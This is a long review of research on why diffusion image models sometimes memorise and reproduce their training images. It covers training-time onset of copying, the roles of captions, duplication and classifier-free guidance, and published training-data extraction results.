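Nasr and colleagues raised the possibility that diffusion models outperform earlier generators because they memorise more. The idea comes from Vitaly Feldman's theory of classifiers. A dataset of n images usually contains many kinds of thing that appear only once. A lone example may be an outlier, or it may represent a kind that makes up about 1/n of all images, and the dataset doesn't show which. If it represents such a kind, memorising it probably improves accuracy on the whole kind, so the best classifier memorises lone examples.

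Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, adapted this theory to diffusion models. At any one noise level, they showed that

total error ≥ error outside the training set + τ₁ × error on lone examples

The number τ₁ is large when many kinds have a frequency of about 1/n. Adding noise blurs different kinds together, so fewer remain rare and τ₁ falls. Fitting lone examples should therefore matter at low noise, where the model adds fine detail, and much less at high noise, where it determines the layout. The theory treats each noise level separately and does not analyse the full sampling process.

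Shah and colleagues then tried to limit memorisation at high noise levels by replacing each training image at those levels with a single, fixed noisy version. They left low-noise training unchanged and tuned the method to match the FID of ordinary training. With 300 CIFAR-10 images, the share of outputs similar enough to count as exact copies fell from 57 to 10 per cent, while FID improved from 25.1 to 23.9. With 1,000 images, the share fell from 43 to 26 per cent and FID barely changed. With 3,000 images, ordinary training already produced fewer than 0.1 per cent exact copies, so there was little room to improve.

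Much of the copying in models trained on very small datasets therefore did not improve FID. This is good evidence against the claim that better models must copy more. But these models copied heavily, so the result can't show whether the rarer copying in large models contributes to their quality.

### Which images do models memorise?

Different kinds of model tend to memorise the same images. Nasr and colleagues found 361 training images in the output of a StyleGAN model trained on half of CIFAR-10, and 244 of them were also among the 1,280 training images that the diffusion models reproduced. If each type of model had memorised images at random, the overlap would have been about 10. Duplicates may explain much of the overlap, since retraining the diffusion models without near-duplicates lowered the number of images they reproduced by 294.

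The membership test was most successful on outliers, pictures that look very different from the rest of CIFAR-10. The images hardest to identify as training images all had exact duplicates in the dataset. When one copy is left out of a training set, the other may remain, so a model counted as trained without the picture may have trained on it anyway. The test's failure on these images does not mean that duplicated pictures are safe from copying.

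Diffusion models seem to copy typical training images earlier in training than unusual ones. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 10,000 portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Each portrait has 40 labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", which the team used to estimate how typical it was. They generated 50,000 images at each of many points in training and recorded when a copy of each portrait first appeared. Copies of typical portraits appeared earlier on average.

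The team found the same pattern with artificial strings of symbols built from common and rare parts. The training strings were all different, so duplication could not explain the result. However, common strings did not appear earlier when rarity depended on the class of the whole string rather than on its parts.

Yet *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026), which also examined generated images, found that isolated pictures were copied more. Merger and Goldt trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and matched each generated image to its nearest training picture. For each training picture, they calculated what share of its matched images were copies. The share was higher for pictures far from their ten nearest neighbours. Their rule for identifying copies compares a generated image's distances to its two nearest training pictures, so it might automatically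 count more copies of isolated pictures. To check this, they replaced the generated images with real test images. The ratio of the two distances then hardly depended on isolation, so the positions of the training pictures alone do not explain the result.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose 200 generated images are closest to a typical picture and 10 of them are copies, while two are closest to an isolated picture and both are copies. The isolated picture has a copy rate of 100 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the typical one. But the typical picture produces five times as many copies, so its first copy will probably appear sooner.

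The papers also define unusual pictures differently, one by label and the other by pixel distance. Their results on CelebA look harder to reconcile, because Merger and Goldt found more copying among portraits with hats, which were more varied than those without. Computing both measures on the same models would show whether the difference in method fully explains the disagreement.

Somepalli and colleagues reported in 2023 that models tend to memorise simple pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images without added duplication, then compared each output's SSCD score with the complexity of its closest training picture. The correlation was −0.32 when they measured complexity by the variety of pixel intensities and −0.29 when they measured it by compressed file size. Simpler pictures tended to have closer matches, but complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the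 variation in the scores.

Some of that relationship may come from the similarity score, since SSCD can falsely match images with simple textures, much as pixel distance does with blue skies. Merger and Goldt measured distance relative to other training images and found less copying of aeroplanes and ships than of cars and trucks. They suggest that pictures of aeroplanes and ships are closer together because of their uniform blue backgrounds.

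An experiment in *From Modes to Memories* shows most directly that a model can retain a picture without being likely to generate it. The researchers trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a different set of extra pictures for each model, repeating each extra picture between 1 and 32 times. The extras ranged from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs to coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rest of the dataset. In 100,000 samples from each model, no extra picture appeared unless the training set contained at least about eight copies, however unusual the picture was.

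The researchers also tested retention directly by giving the denoiser a picture, repeatedly feeding its output back in at a fixed noise level, and checking whether the picture survived. A picture's critical scale is the highest noise level at which it survives. They counted a picture as retained if its critical scale exceeded that of 95 per cent of similar pictures that neither model had trained on. By this test, ordinary photographs needed about eight copies to be retained, but the coloured digits needed only one. The test also detected 88 per cent of the digits that never appeared in the samples.

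The paper explains the difference with a simplified case in which an ideal denoiser has learned one picture and a single neighbour at distance d. If the picture makes up a small share θ of the training data, its critical scale is approximately

d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

The critical scale doubles when the distance doubles, but rises by only about 4 per cent when the number of copies goes from one to two in 10,000, although this doubles the picture's share of the data. Repeated denoising can therefore preserve an outlier that random sampling rarely produces.

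This is consistent with the membership test's success on outliers, because that test supplies the picture and does not require the model to generate it. A caption may also help a model generate an outlier, as may have happened with the three unduplicated pictures that Imagen reproduced.

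## When generalisation gives way to copying: the CelebA training runs

A diffusion model that copies its training images may have produced only new ones earlier in training. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked this change by training the same network on datasets of different sizes and counting copies as training progressed.

The training runs used faces from CelebA, cropped and shrunk to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 faces. The denoiser was a U-Net, a common design that shrinks an image through several layers and then enlarges it again, with about 4 million parameters. It received no captions or labels. Each training step ran the network on a batch of up to 512 faces and adjusted its parameters slightly to lower the loss.

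At 40 points in each run, the team generated 10,000 images and measured their FID against faces outside the training set. They identified copies with the one-third distance rule that Gu and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10.

### The window before copying begins

FID fell quickly at first and levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images, and their share of the output then rose. A model can therefore produce good new images between about 100,000 and 300n steps.

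This window closes at about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and about 9.8 million steps for 32,768 images. The larger dataset has 32 times as many images, but its window is about 47 times as long because both windows open after the same number of training steps.

The table applies the two figures to four dataset sizes. The last column follows from the batch size, which was 512 or the dataset size, whichever was smaller.

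| Training images | Good images from about | Copies from about | Views of each image by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps | 38,000 |
| 512 | 100,000 steps | 154,000 steps | 154,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps | 154,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps | 154,000 |

By this arithmetic, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images has no window, because it starts to copy before its images are good. The onset of copying for 32,768 images is also estimated from the rule. After 11 million training steps, that model's loss on new faces was still close to its loss on the training faces, so any copying was probably slight.

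The change is clearest in the run with 1,024 faces. None of the generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2 per cent were after 1.62 million. The network and the data were the same at both points, so only the extra training can explain the difference.

Developers can use the loss to predict when copying is approaching. Early in a run, the model's loss is almost the same on training faces and new ones, which suggests that the denoiser does not yet depend on the particular faces in its training set. Later, the loss keeps falling on training faces but rises on new ones. This split always comes some time before the first copies, and it also comes later in larger datasets. A developer who holds back some images from training can therefore detect the split and stop before copying starts (early stopping). With a very large dataset, the training budget may run out before copying starts.

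Doubling the width of the U-Net, which roughly quadruples its parameters, halved both the time to good images and the time to the first copies. The smallest dataset for which good images appear before copies therefore stayed about the same size, at least between the 1 and 16 million parameters that the team tested.

### Why copying comes late

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to neural networks' tendency to fit smooth functions much earlier than steep, irregular ones. The empirical score, which sends every sample back to a training image, is very irregular at low noise. The score of the whole population of faces is much smoother, so a network can approximate it long before fitting the individual training images.

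In the one-dimensional example with training points −1 and +1, the denoiser that minimises the training loss at noise level 0.3 is tanh(x/0.09). It rises from about −0.80 to +0.80 as x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, and is nearly flat on either side. If −1 and +1 were just two draws from a standard normal distribution, the best denoiser for that distribution would be x/(1 + σ²), a straight line with slope 0.92 at this noise level. For an input of 0.4, the line gives 0.37, while the tanh curve gives almost exactly +1. A network that has learned only the line will produce new values, and it begins to copy once it has also learned the steep rise between the training points.

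The team worked out the timing exactly for a simplified network with two layers, in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the second one learns. The training data are random points with d coordinates. There are n of them, and the network has p random features. Training then consists of many independent adjustments, and the error left in each one after time τ is proportional to

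exp(−c λ τ)

where c is the same for all of them and λ sets the speed. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the adjustments that affect the loss fall into two groups:

- About d of them have λ of order p/d. They bring the network close to the true score, and the time they take does not depend on n.
- About n of them, as many as there are training points, have λ of order p/n. They fit the training points themselves, and take longer by a factor of order n/d.

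Doubling the dataset therefore doubles the time to memorisation but leaves the time to generalisation unchanged, as in the experiments on faces. If n exceeds p, the simplified network lacks the capacity to memorise its data however long it trains. The theory covers random data and a network far simpler than a U-Net, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that the same thing happens with real images.

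### Does copying come from seeing each image too often?

A simpler explanation may be that a network starts copying an image once it has trained on it a certain number of times. With a fixed batch size, each image comes up less often in a larger dataset, so it takes longer to reach that count. The table gives about 154,000 views per image at the onset for every dataset of 512 images or more.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether the onset of copying depends only on how many times a model has trained on each image. They put the whole dataset in every batch, for datasets of 128 to 512 faces, so after any given number of steps all the models had trained on each of their images the same number of times. The onset still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. A model with four times as many faces started copying after training on each face about four times as often.

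This rules out the number of times the model sees each image as the sole cause of copying, though only for small sets of faces. The team found the same pattern with up to 4,096 artificial data points. Copying still appears only if training continues. The test used repeated passes through a dataset of different images, so it does not show what happens when one image appears in the dataset many times.

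In experiments on CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu used batches of 16 to 128 images and found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation began. Each image had therefore been used about the same number of times by then, as the simpler explanation predicts. If this pattern continued up to batches containing the whole dataset, memorisation would begin at the same step for every dataset size, which is the opposite of what Bonnaire and colleagues measured. The two teams used different images, batch sizes and optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters. The optimiser alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Bonnaire and colleagues also obtained their result on artificial data with Adam, which Marion and Wu used.

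### Limited capacity and large learning rates

Other researchers explain the absence of copying by the size of the network. A denoiser with too few parameters can't store every training image, so it has to learn something more general. Gu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 for ten times the usual number of passes and looked for the largest dataset at which at least 90 per cent of the output was copied. This was about 1,000 images for their standard network and about 5,000 for a network two and a half times as wide. Adding layers raised the number only up to a point, after which it fell.

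*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason by proving that a network approximating the empirical score must grow with the number of training images, while the true score has a compact representation whose size does not depend on that number.

In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict the network size at which a trained model switches from generating new samples to copying its training data. Using artificial data drawn from several clusters, they compared the training loss of two ideal denoisers, one based on the true clusters and one that memorises as many training points as its size allows. When the network is small, the memorising denoiser leaves out so many points that its loss is higher. Its loss falls as the network grows, and the predicted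 switch comes at the size where it drops below the loss of the cluster-based denoiser. In their experiments, the predicted size was very close to the actual one.

However, capacity can't be the whole explanation. The U-Net trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but nearly half its output was copies later in training, so it had enough capacity to copy. Limited capacity may explain why some models never copy, but the window before copying began in this run must come from the training process.

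The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, may also matter. Marion and Wu describe a proof from their earlier work with two colleagues that large learning rates prevent a model from reaching the minimum of the training loss. Consider a single parameter w with the loss ½kw², where k measures how sharply the loss curves. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηk)w. If ηk is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum at w = 0 and lands farther from it than before. The denoising loss tends to curve sharply at its exact minimum, so a large enough learning rate should keep the model from reaching it.

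Their CIFAR-10 experiments support this only in part. Larger learning rates delayed memorisation, even after adjusting for the larger steps, and the best images before memorisation were better. But the theory describes where training finally settles, and these benefits appeared long before training had settled.

### Is the absence of copying explained?

Marion and Wu argue that the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise their data is "largely resolved". Their explanation is that training stops early and that the time to memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They note that Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart independently found the same proportionality in 2025.

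Their own evidence comes from models with 3 to 201 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They defined the onset of memorisation as the point where the losses on training and test images diverged. The time to onset grew in proportion to the number of training images, as in the CelebA runs. Larger datasets also produced better images and a slower rise in copying once it began.

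Larger networks memorised sooner but produced better images before they did. This is evidence against any theory in which only the ratio of network size to dataset size matters. Under such a theory, enlarging the network should have the opposite effect to enlarging the dataset, but both improved the images.

Marion and Wu think the important open question is what a model learns before it begins to memorise. One of their results suggests that this phase is poorly understood. During training, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again, although they had expected it to fall steadily until memorisation set in. The training loss was already low when the distance rose. The same pattern appeared whether they used training images or test images for the comparison, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain it. They suspected that the model was learning to handle different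 noise levels at different times, but found no such pattern in the losses. Similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the effect, and Marion and Wu leave its cause open.

Their claim about copying seems right for the typical output of a large model. But it is extrapolated, because nobody has trained a model on hundreds of millions of images until it copied most of them. The claim is also about when memorisation begins overall, so we can infer little from it about the few images that a model copies much earlier than the rest.

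### What a model learns before it copies

A model that produces good new images must have learned something about images in general. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much what a model learns depends on its particular training images. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, divided it into two sets with no images in common, and trained a separate model on each. They then had both models generate images from the same random noise.

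With up to 100 training images each, the two models returned faces from their own training sets. With 1,000, their output still resembled a training face but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face, which was in neither training set. The team got the same result with photographs of bedrooms.

For some starting noise, the two models followed the same path for about half the sampling process and then produced different faces. But in most of the examples, replacing every training image with a different one from the same collection hardly changed the output. That is stronger evidence of generalisation than a lack of close matches, because a distance test can miss a copy.

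Many different functions could fit 100,000 examples, so this agreement needs explaining. Kadkhodaie and colleagues think the network's design favours functions that suit photographs. They found that the network breaks an image into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas. It then removes noise by keeping the strong patterns and shrinking the weak ones, which are mostly noise.

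To test this, they rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random way. This loses no information, so an ideal denoiser could put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and rearrange them again. Yet a network trained on the scrambled faces removed noise much less well than one trained on ordinary faces. The network's design therefore helps with images in which neighbouring pixels are related.

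The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of early stopping. The team trained every model for 1,000 passes through its data. The models with 100,000 images had not begun to copy by then, and the team did not train them longer to see whether they would.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, went further and predicted individual images. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The network's output at each pixel therefore depends only on a patch of surrounding pixels, and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

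They then worked out the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. The exact minimiser of the training loss compares the whole noisy image with each whole training image. The restricted version does this separately at every pixel u, using only the patch around it. If the patches must also come from the same position, the estimate is

D(u) = Σᵢ wᵢ(u) yᵢ(u) / Σᵢ wᵢ(u), where wᵢ(u) = exp(−‖patch of x at u − patch of yᵢ at u‖² / 2σ²)

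Here x is the noisy image and yᵢ(u) is the value of training image i at pixel u. The left side of the picture can now move towards one training image while the right side moves towards another. With 1,000 training images, two regions too far apart to affect each other could combine in up to a million ways. Because the network treats all positions alike, it can also use a patch from one part of a training image in a different part of the new image. The new image is a mosaic of training patches that fit together where they meet.

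In this account, restricting the denoiser to patches and treating all positions alike both contribute to novelty, but most of it comes from the restriction to patches. A denoiser that treats all positions alike but uses the whole image can produce only shifted copies of its training images.

Kamb and Ganguli computed these mosaics directly from the training images, without training a network. They fitted only the patch size at each stage of sampling, which starts large and shrinks. They then compared the mosaics with the output of trained convolutional networks that started from the same noise. On four datasets of small images, including CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the mosaics typically accounted for about 95 per cent of the pixel variation in the networks' output, for the type of network that the theory fitted best. The theory also explains why such models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs.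 Late in sampling the patches are small, so nothing coordinates distant parts of the picture.

The prediction is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence one another. On CIFAR-10, the share fell to about 77 per cent. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention turns the mosaic into coherent objects. This weaker fit limits how far their account applies to copying in large models such as Stable Diffusion, which use attention. The U-Net in the CelebA runs also used attention, and it eventually copied whole faces. A network's design may shape the new images it produces without preventing it from copying later.

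### Removing one image at a time

If two models trained on different faces generate nearly the same image, it is hard to attribute that image to any one training image. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) measured how much a generated image would change if one training image were missing and everything else, including the starting noise, stayed the same.

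Answering this by retraining would require a new model for every training image. Dai and Gifford avoided retraining with a method they had introduced in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They train several small diffusion models, each on a different part of the data, and average their predictions to make one larger model. To remove an image's influence, they switch off every small model that trained on it.

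Removing one image without losing others is difficult. Dai and Gifford assign each image to its own combination of small models, with the same number of models in each combination. With four small models and two per image, there are six combinations. If an image is assigned to models 1 and 2, switching those off leaves models 3 and 4, and every other image is assigned to at least one of them. Twenty small models, with ten per image, give 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

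For each generated image, the team removed every training image in turn and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. A large radius means that at least one training image strongly affected the generated image. They built 24 of these combined models, using 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections. The average radius fell steadily as the dataset grew, a trend they call attribution decay. The same trend appeared when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

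Removing one image from a larger dataset removes a smaller share of it, which might have explained why the radius fell as the dataset grew. Dai and Gifford therefore divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, so they always removed about 1 per cent of the images. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell when they trained on each image the same number of times, and when they retrained 1,280 ordinary models from scratch, each with one image left out.

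For a collection of digits with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whichever training image the team removed. More often, the images changed slightly. The results also cast doubt on the common practice of tracing a generated picture to the training image it most resembles. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a landscape whose nearest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the painter Thomas Jones. When the team removed all of Jones's works, the model produced almost the same landscape.

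However, a small radius does not prove that an image is new. Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of one photograph and the model reproduces it. Removing one copy leaves 99 others, so the output would probably barely change. By this measure the image is unattributable, even though it is a near-copy. This example is an inference, but Dai and Gifford suggest something similar. They think attribution decays because large datasets repeat the same features many times, and they expect that removing duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute. They also note that an average over many outputs is a poor guide to rare ones, and that models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies.

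### Why large models still copy a few images

The copies from Stable Diffusion are hard to reconcile with a rule of 300 steps per training image. The model's training set contained 160 million images, according to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, so under the rule copying would begin after 48 billion steps. Stable Diffusion has more than 200 times as many parameters as the CelebA network, so it should be about 15 times as wide, and wider networks start copying sooner. Adjusting for width lowers the estimate to about 3 billion steps. This calculation applies the rule far beyond the models it came from, and large models usually train with Adam, which needs far fewer steps. But Marion and Wu also expect copying on large datasets to begin only after an unreasonable amount of training, and the extraction attack on Stable Diffusion still recovered 107 training images.

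One likely reason is that the rule describes a whole dataset of different images, while models copy particular images. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. An image with 100 copies among 160 million has the same share of the data as one image among 1.6 million. If the onset of copying depended only on that share, copying would begin 100 times sooner, after about 30 million steps by the same rough calculation. The team did not test this in the CelebA runs, because they did not vary the number of duplicates.

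Duplication may not fully explain copying, and it can't explain the three images that Imagen reproduced even though each appeared only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion and Imagen also use text prompts, which the CelebA models did not. Gu and colleagues found that even meaningless labels can greatly increase copying. Their model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had produced no copies, but when they gave the same images random labels, more than 65 per cent of the output was copied. A large dataset may therefore do little to prevent the copying of an image whose label or caption sets it apart from the rest.

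## How captions help a model retrieve a training image: the LAION-10k experiments

A label or caption can set one training image apart from the rest. In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues tested whether this makes text-to-image models copy that image. They first found about 50 groups of near-identical pictures among 8 million LAION images, each group with at least 250 members, and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each group. The model reproduced pictures from some groups, but only when the captions within the group were also alike.

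That is only a correlation. Pictures that always appear with the same caption may differ in other ways too. For instance, they may mostly be logos or product templates. The team therefore trained models in which they controlled the captions and the duplication.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of measure

The team made each model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1, which means continuing its training on a small dataset. They used LAION-10k, which contains 10,000 random LAION images with their web captions, and Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes without captions. In most runs, they trained only the denoiser and left the text encoder unchanged. Training took 100,000 steps with 16 images each, so a model trained on LAION-10k used each image about 160 times on average.

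The team then generated 4,000 images from each model, using the same kind of prompt as in training, and computed the SSCD score between each generated image and its closest training image. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of these scores, which the top 200 images exceed.

An average would hide the copies among the many images that copy nothing. Suppose every output scores 0.3, and then 240 of the 4,000 become copies that score 0.9. The average rises by less than 0.04, while the 95th percentile rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If only 160 outputs became copies, however, the percentile would not move at all. *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of extraction from models without captions, adds that the percentile can't show how many different training images a model copies; the top 200 outputs could all be the same picture.

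Fine-tuning on LAION-10k without duplication gave a score of 0.638. The original Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored much lower against the same pictures, so this copying arose during fine-tuning.

### Four kinds of caption

The team compared four ways of captioning the Imagenette photographs. The descriptions came from BLIP, a network that writes captions for images.

| Caption | Who shares it | Copying | FID |
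|---|---|---|---|
| "An image" | Every picture | Lowest | 40.6 |
| "An image of" and the class name | Every picture in the class | In between | 47.4 |
| Description by BLIP | Usually one picture | Highest | 17.7 |
| Six random tokens (words or parts of words) | One picture | In between | 39.8 |

Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory, because a detailed description usually fits only one picture in the dataset. The caption "An image" fits every picture, so it can't retrieve a particular one.

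Random captions are also unique to their pictures, yet they caused less copying than descriptions. The team concludes that a caption is best at retrieving a training image when it relates to what the picture shows. This is probably because Stable Diffusion had already learned to draw what a description mentions. Fine-tuning only had to narrow "a church with a tall spire" down to one particular church, whereas it had to link six random words to a church from scratch.

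When the team also trained the text encoder, copying rose for all four kinds of caption, most clearly for descriptions and random words. This fits the comparison of captions to keys, because a trainable encoder gives the model a second way to tell captions apart.

The model with descriptions may have a higher similarity score partly because it matches the dataset better in general, rather than because it copies more individual pictures. The team measured FID against the training images, and this model's images were far closer to them as a set than the other three models' were.

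### Repeating the picture without repeating the caption

If a model uses a caption to retrieve a particular training picture, then repeating the picture with different captions should lead to less copying than repeating it with the same caption. The team calls the first partial duplication and the second full duplication. They made the chosen pictures five times as likely as the others to be sampled in training. For partial duplication, they used BLIP to write 20 captions for each picture.

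On LAION-10k, full duplication raised the similarity score from 0.638, the score without duplicates, to 0.663, while partial duplication lowered it to 0.576. As the amount of duplication increased, copying rose with full duplication and fell with partial duplication. FID worsened moderately at the higher levels.

When every picture had about 20 captions, repeating pictures increased copying, raising the score from 0.420 to 0.470. The earlier comparison does not show that repetition protects a picture, because the model without duplicates also had only one caption per picture. In that comparison, the variety of captions more than offset the effect of repetition, which is why the team went on to propose varied captions as a defence.

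The fall in copying with more partial duplication is also less certain than the gap between partial and full duplication. The gap appeared at every training length the team tried, but the paper's appendix describes similarity as rising with duplication on both datasets. The appendix suggests that BLIP's captions for an Imagenette photograph may be so alike that partial duplication amounts to full duplication on that dataset.

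The effect of "diverse captions" therefore depends on how the captions vary. Copying is more likely when captions differ from picture to picture, because each caption identifies one picture, but less likely when the same picture has several captions.

Using several captions for a picture would not stop the ideal denoiser described earlier from copying it. Each of the 20 captions still belongs to a single picture, so a model that minimised its loss exactly would return that picture for any of them. The protection must come from training that stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If a model trains on a picture 160 times with 20 captions, it trains on each pairing only about eight times. Longer training should then weaken the protection. Copying did increase with training under partial duplication too, though it stayed below the level for full duplication.

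### Labels without meaning

Descriptions caused more copying than random words in Stable Diffusion, but Gu and colleagues found that the meaning of labels made little difference in their experiments. They trained small models on CIFAR-10 with its ten true class labels, then with ten labels assigned at random. The share of copied images stayed about the same, but image quality, measured by FID, was worse with the random labels.

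The number of labels mattered far more. With one label for all 5,000 training images, about 10 per cent of the output was copied, similar to a model without labels. With 1,000 random labels, over 90 per cent was copied. The team found the same pattern with 2,000 portraits from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. The share rose from about 20 per cent with one label to over 90 per cent with 400. Both models that copied heavily had an average of five images per label.

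A random label carries no information about an image, but it divides the dataset. The ideal denoiser for a label averages only the images with that label, so 1,000 labels turn one task with 5,000 images into 1,000 tasks with five images each. Real networks divide the task less completely, because all the labels share the same parameters. With the ten true labels, each class had about 500 of the 5,000 images, and 23 per cent of the output was copied. A model without labels, trained on 1,000 images, copied 92 per cent of the time. If each label had its own network, each network would have trained on only about 500 images, and much more than 23 per cent of the output should have been copied.

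Differences in training may help explain why the two studies disagree. Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, so their networks had to learn both true and random labels, and they continued for up to 40,000 passes through the data. Somepalli and colleagues started from a model that already connected words with pictures and made about 160 passes. Together the results suggest that how finely captions divide the data limits how much copying is possible, and that a pretrained model reaches that limit faster when the captions describe the images. If so, random captions should lead to as much copying as descriptive ones after enough fine-tuning, but neither team tested this.

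Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small subsets of Imagenette, captioning each image either "a picture" or "a picture of" plus the class name. With 400 images, adding the class name raised the share of copies from 22 to 47 per cent. With 1,000 images it rose from 2.9 to 10.7 per cent, and with 2,000 images both shares were below 0.3 per cent. Class names both divide the data into groups and describe the images, so this test can't separate the two effects. But it shows that even a coarse division into ten groups can matter when the dataset is small.

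### What guidance does in the first steps

The caption also has an effect during generation, when classifier-free guidance amplifies it. To measure how much this contributes to copying, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, generated 50 images from each of 436 of Webster's prompts at a guidance scale of 7.5, then repeated this at a scale of 1, which does not amplify the prompt's effect. The images generated with stronger guidance were consistently closer to being copies of training images.

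Their explanation starts at the first denoising step, when the input x′ is almost pure noise and a, the fraction that sets how much of the picture remains, is close to 0. Without the prompt, nothing in the input points to a particular picture, and the network's noise estimate is approximately x′ itself. With a memorised prompt, the estimate also contains the training image x:

ε_with ≈ x′ − √(a / (1 − a)) · x

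Combining the two estimates at guidance scale s, and converting the result into an estimate of the clean image, gives

estimated image ≈ s · x

The first estimate is the training image when s = 1, and the same image scaled up roughly 7.5 times when s = 7.5. Here x is the compressed latent that Stable Diffusion works on. A later version of the analysis replaces this with a slightly different result, in which guidance multiplies the difference between the training image and the average of the data.

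The sampler mixes each estimate into the input for the next step. After a few steps, the input therefore contains more of the training image, and less of the starting noise, than the noise schedule specifies. Two runs with the same prompt differ only in their starting noise, so they converge on the same picture. The prompt also begins to affect the estimate made without it, because the network's input now contains part of the training image.

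Kim and colleagues report that departures from the noise schedule correlate almost perfectly with the severity of copying. Some of that correlation may arise simply because both quantities depend on how much of the training image is present. The comparison between guidance scales is better evidence because the prompts and the model stayed the same.

The model memorises an image during training, and guidance strengthens the pull towards it during sampling. Even at a guidance scale of 1, the model's estimates were closer to the training image for memorised prompts than for others, as one would expect from overfitting. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) give a similar account in *Classifier-Free Guidance Inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, in which part of the denoising process forms an "attraction basin" that steers samples towards a memorised image if guidance is on. Turning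 guidance off until the sample has left the basin is one of the defences tested on known trigger prompts.

According to *Broken Memories* (2026), excessively strong guidance can also change the sample so much in the early and middle steps that it overshoots, leaving oversharpened edges and broken textures in the final image.

*Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-centric Perspective* (2026) questions whether the earliest denoising steps deserve so much weight. It points out that these steps contribute little to training, and doubts that the network's estimates there are informative enough to direct the rest of the process. For memorised prompts, Webster's one-step copies are good evidence that the early estimates are informative enough.

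*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compared the denoising errors of CIFAR-10 models at each noise level and found that intermediate levels were the most prone to memorisation. This need not conflict with Kim and colleagues' account. Without a caption, the best estimate from nearly pure noise is close to the average of all the training images, whether or not the model has memorised them. A caption that belongs to only one training image identifies that image even at this noise level, so copying can begin at the first step.

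### Models without captions

Models trained without captions can still reproduce training images, although people often assume they are safe, as Chen and colleagues write. Somepalli and colleagues observed that such models often did not copy, but small models without captions had already reproduced 1,280 training images in the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

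Chen and colleagues reasoned that a model can group similar unlabelled pictures, and that these groups could be used in place of captions. Their method, SIDE (Surrogate Conditional Data Extraction), groups the model's generated images by similarity, then uses the groups as substitute labels to steer further generation. The attacker needs full access to the model but not to its training images.

The experiments compared SIDE with ordinary sampling from the same models, which were trained without labels. The table gives the number of generated images with an SSCD score above 0.6, calculated from the published percentages. The first three datasets are versions of CelebA.

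| Training data | Images generated | Ordinary sampling | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 51,200 | about 23 | about 72 |
| CelebA-25000 | 50,000 | 0 | 15 |
| Full CelebA | 5,120 | 0 | about 1 |
| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0 | 1 |

These results refute the claim that a model trained without captions can't leak its training images, but they don't show that such models leak much. The results for full CelebA and ImageNet are based on about one image each, and the team recognised the copies by comparing them with the training set, which an outside attacker would not have. SIDE also found more matches in Stable Diffusion 1.5 than the older attack did, but that model was trained with captions.

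On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues counted 2.6 per cent of SIDE's output as highly similar to a training image. *MGE* (2026), which presents a competing attack, repeated SIDE on the same dataset and reports a success rate of 0.073 per cent. SIDE recovered 96 different training images in that test, and the newer attack recovered 141. Success rates like these depend heavily on the model and on the definition of a copy.

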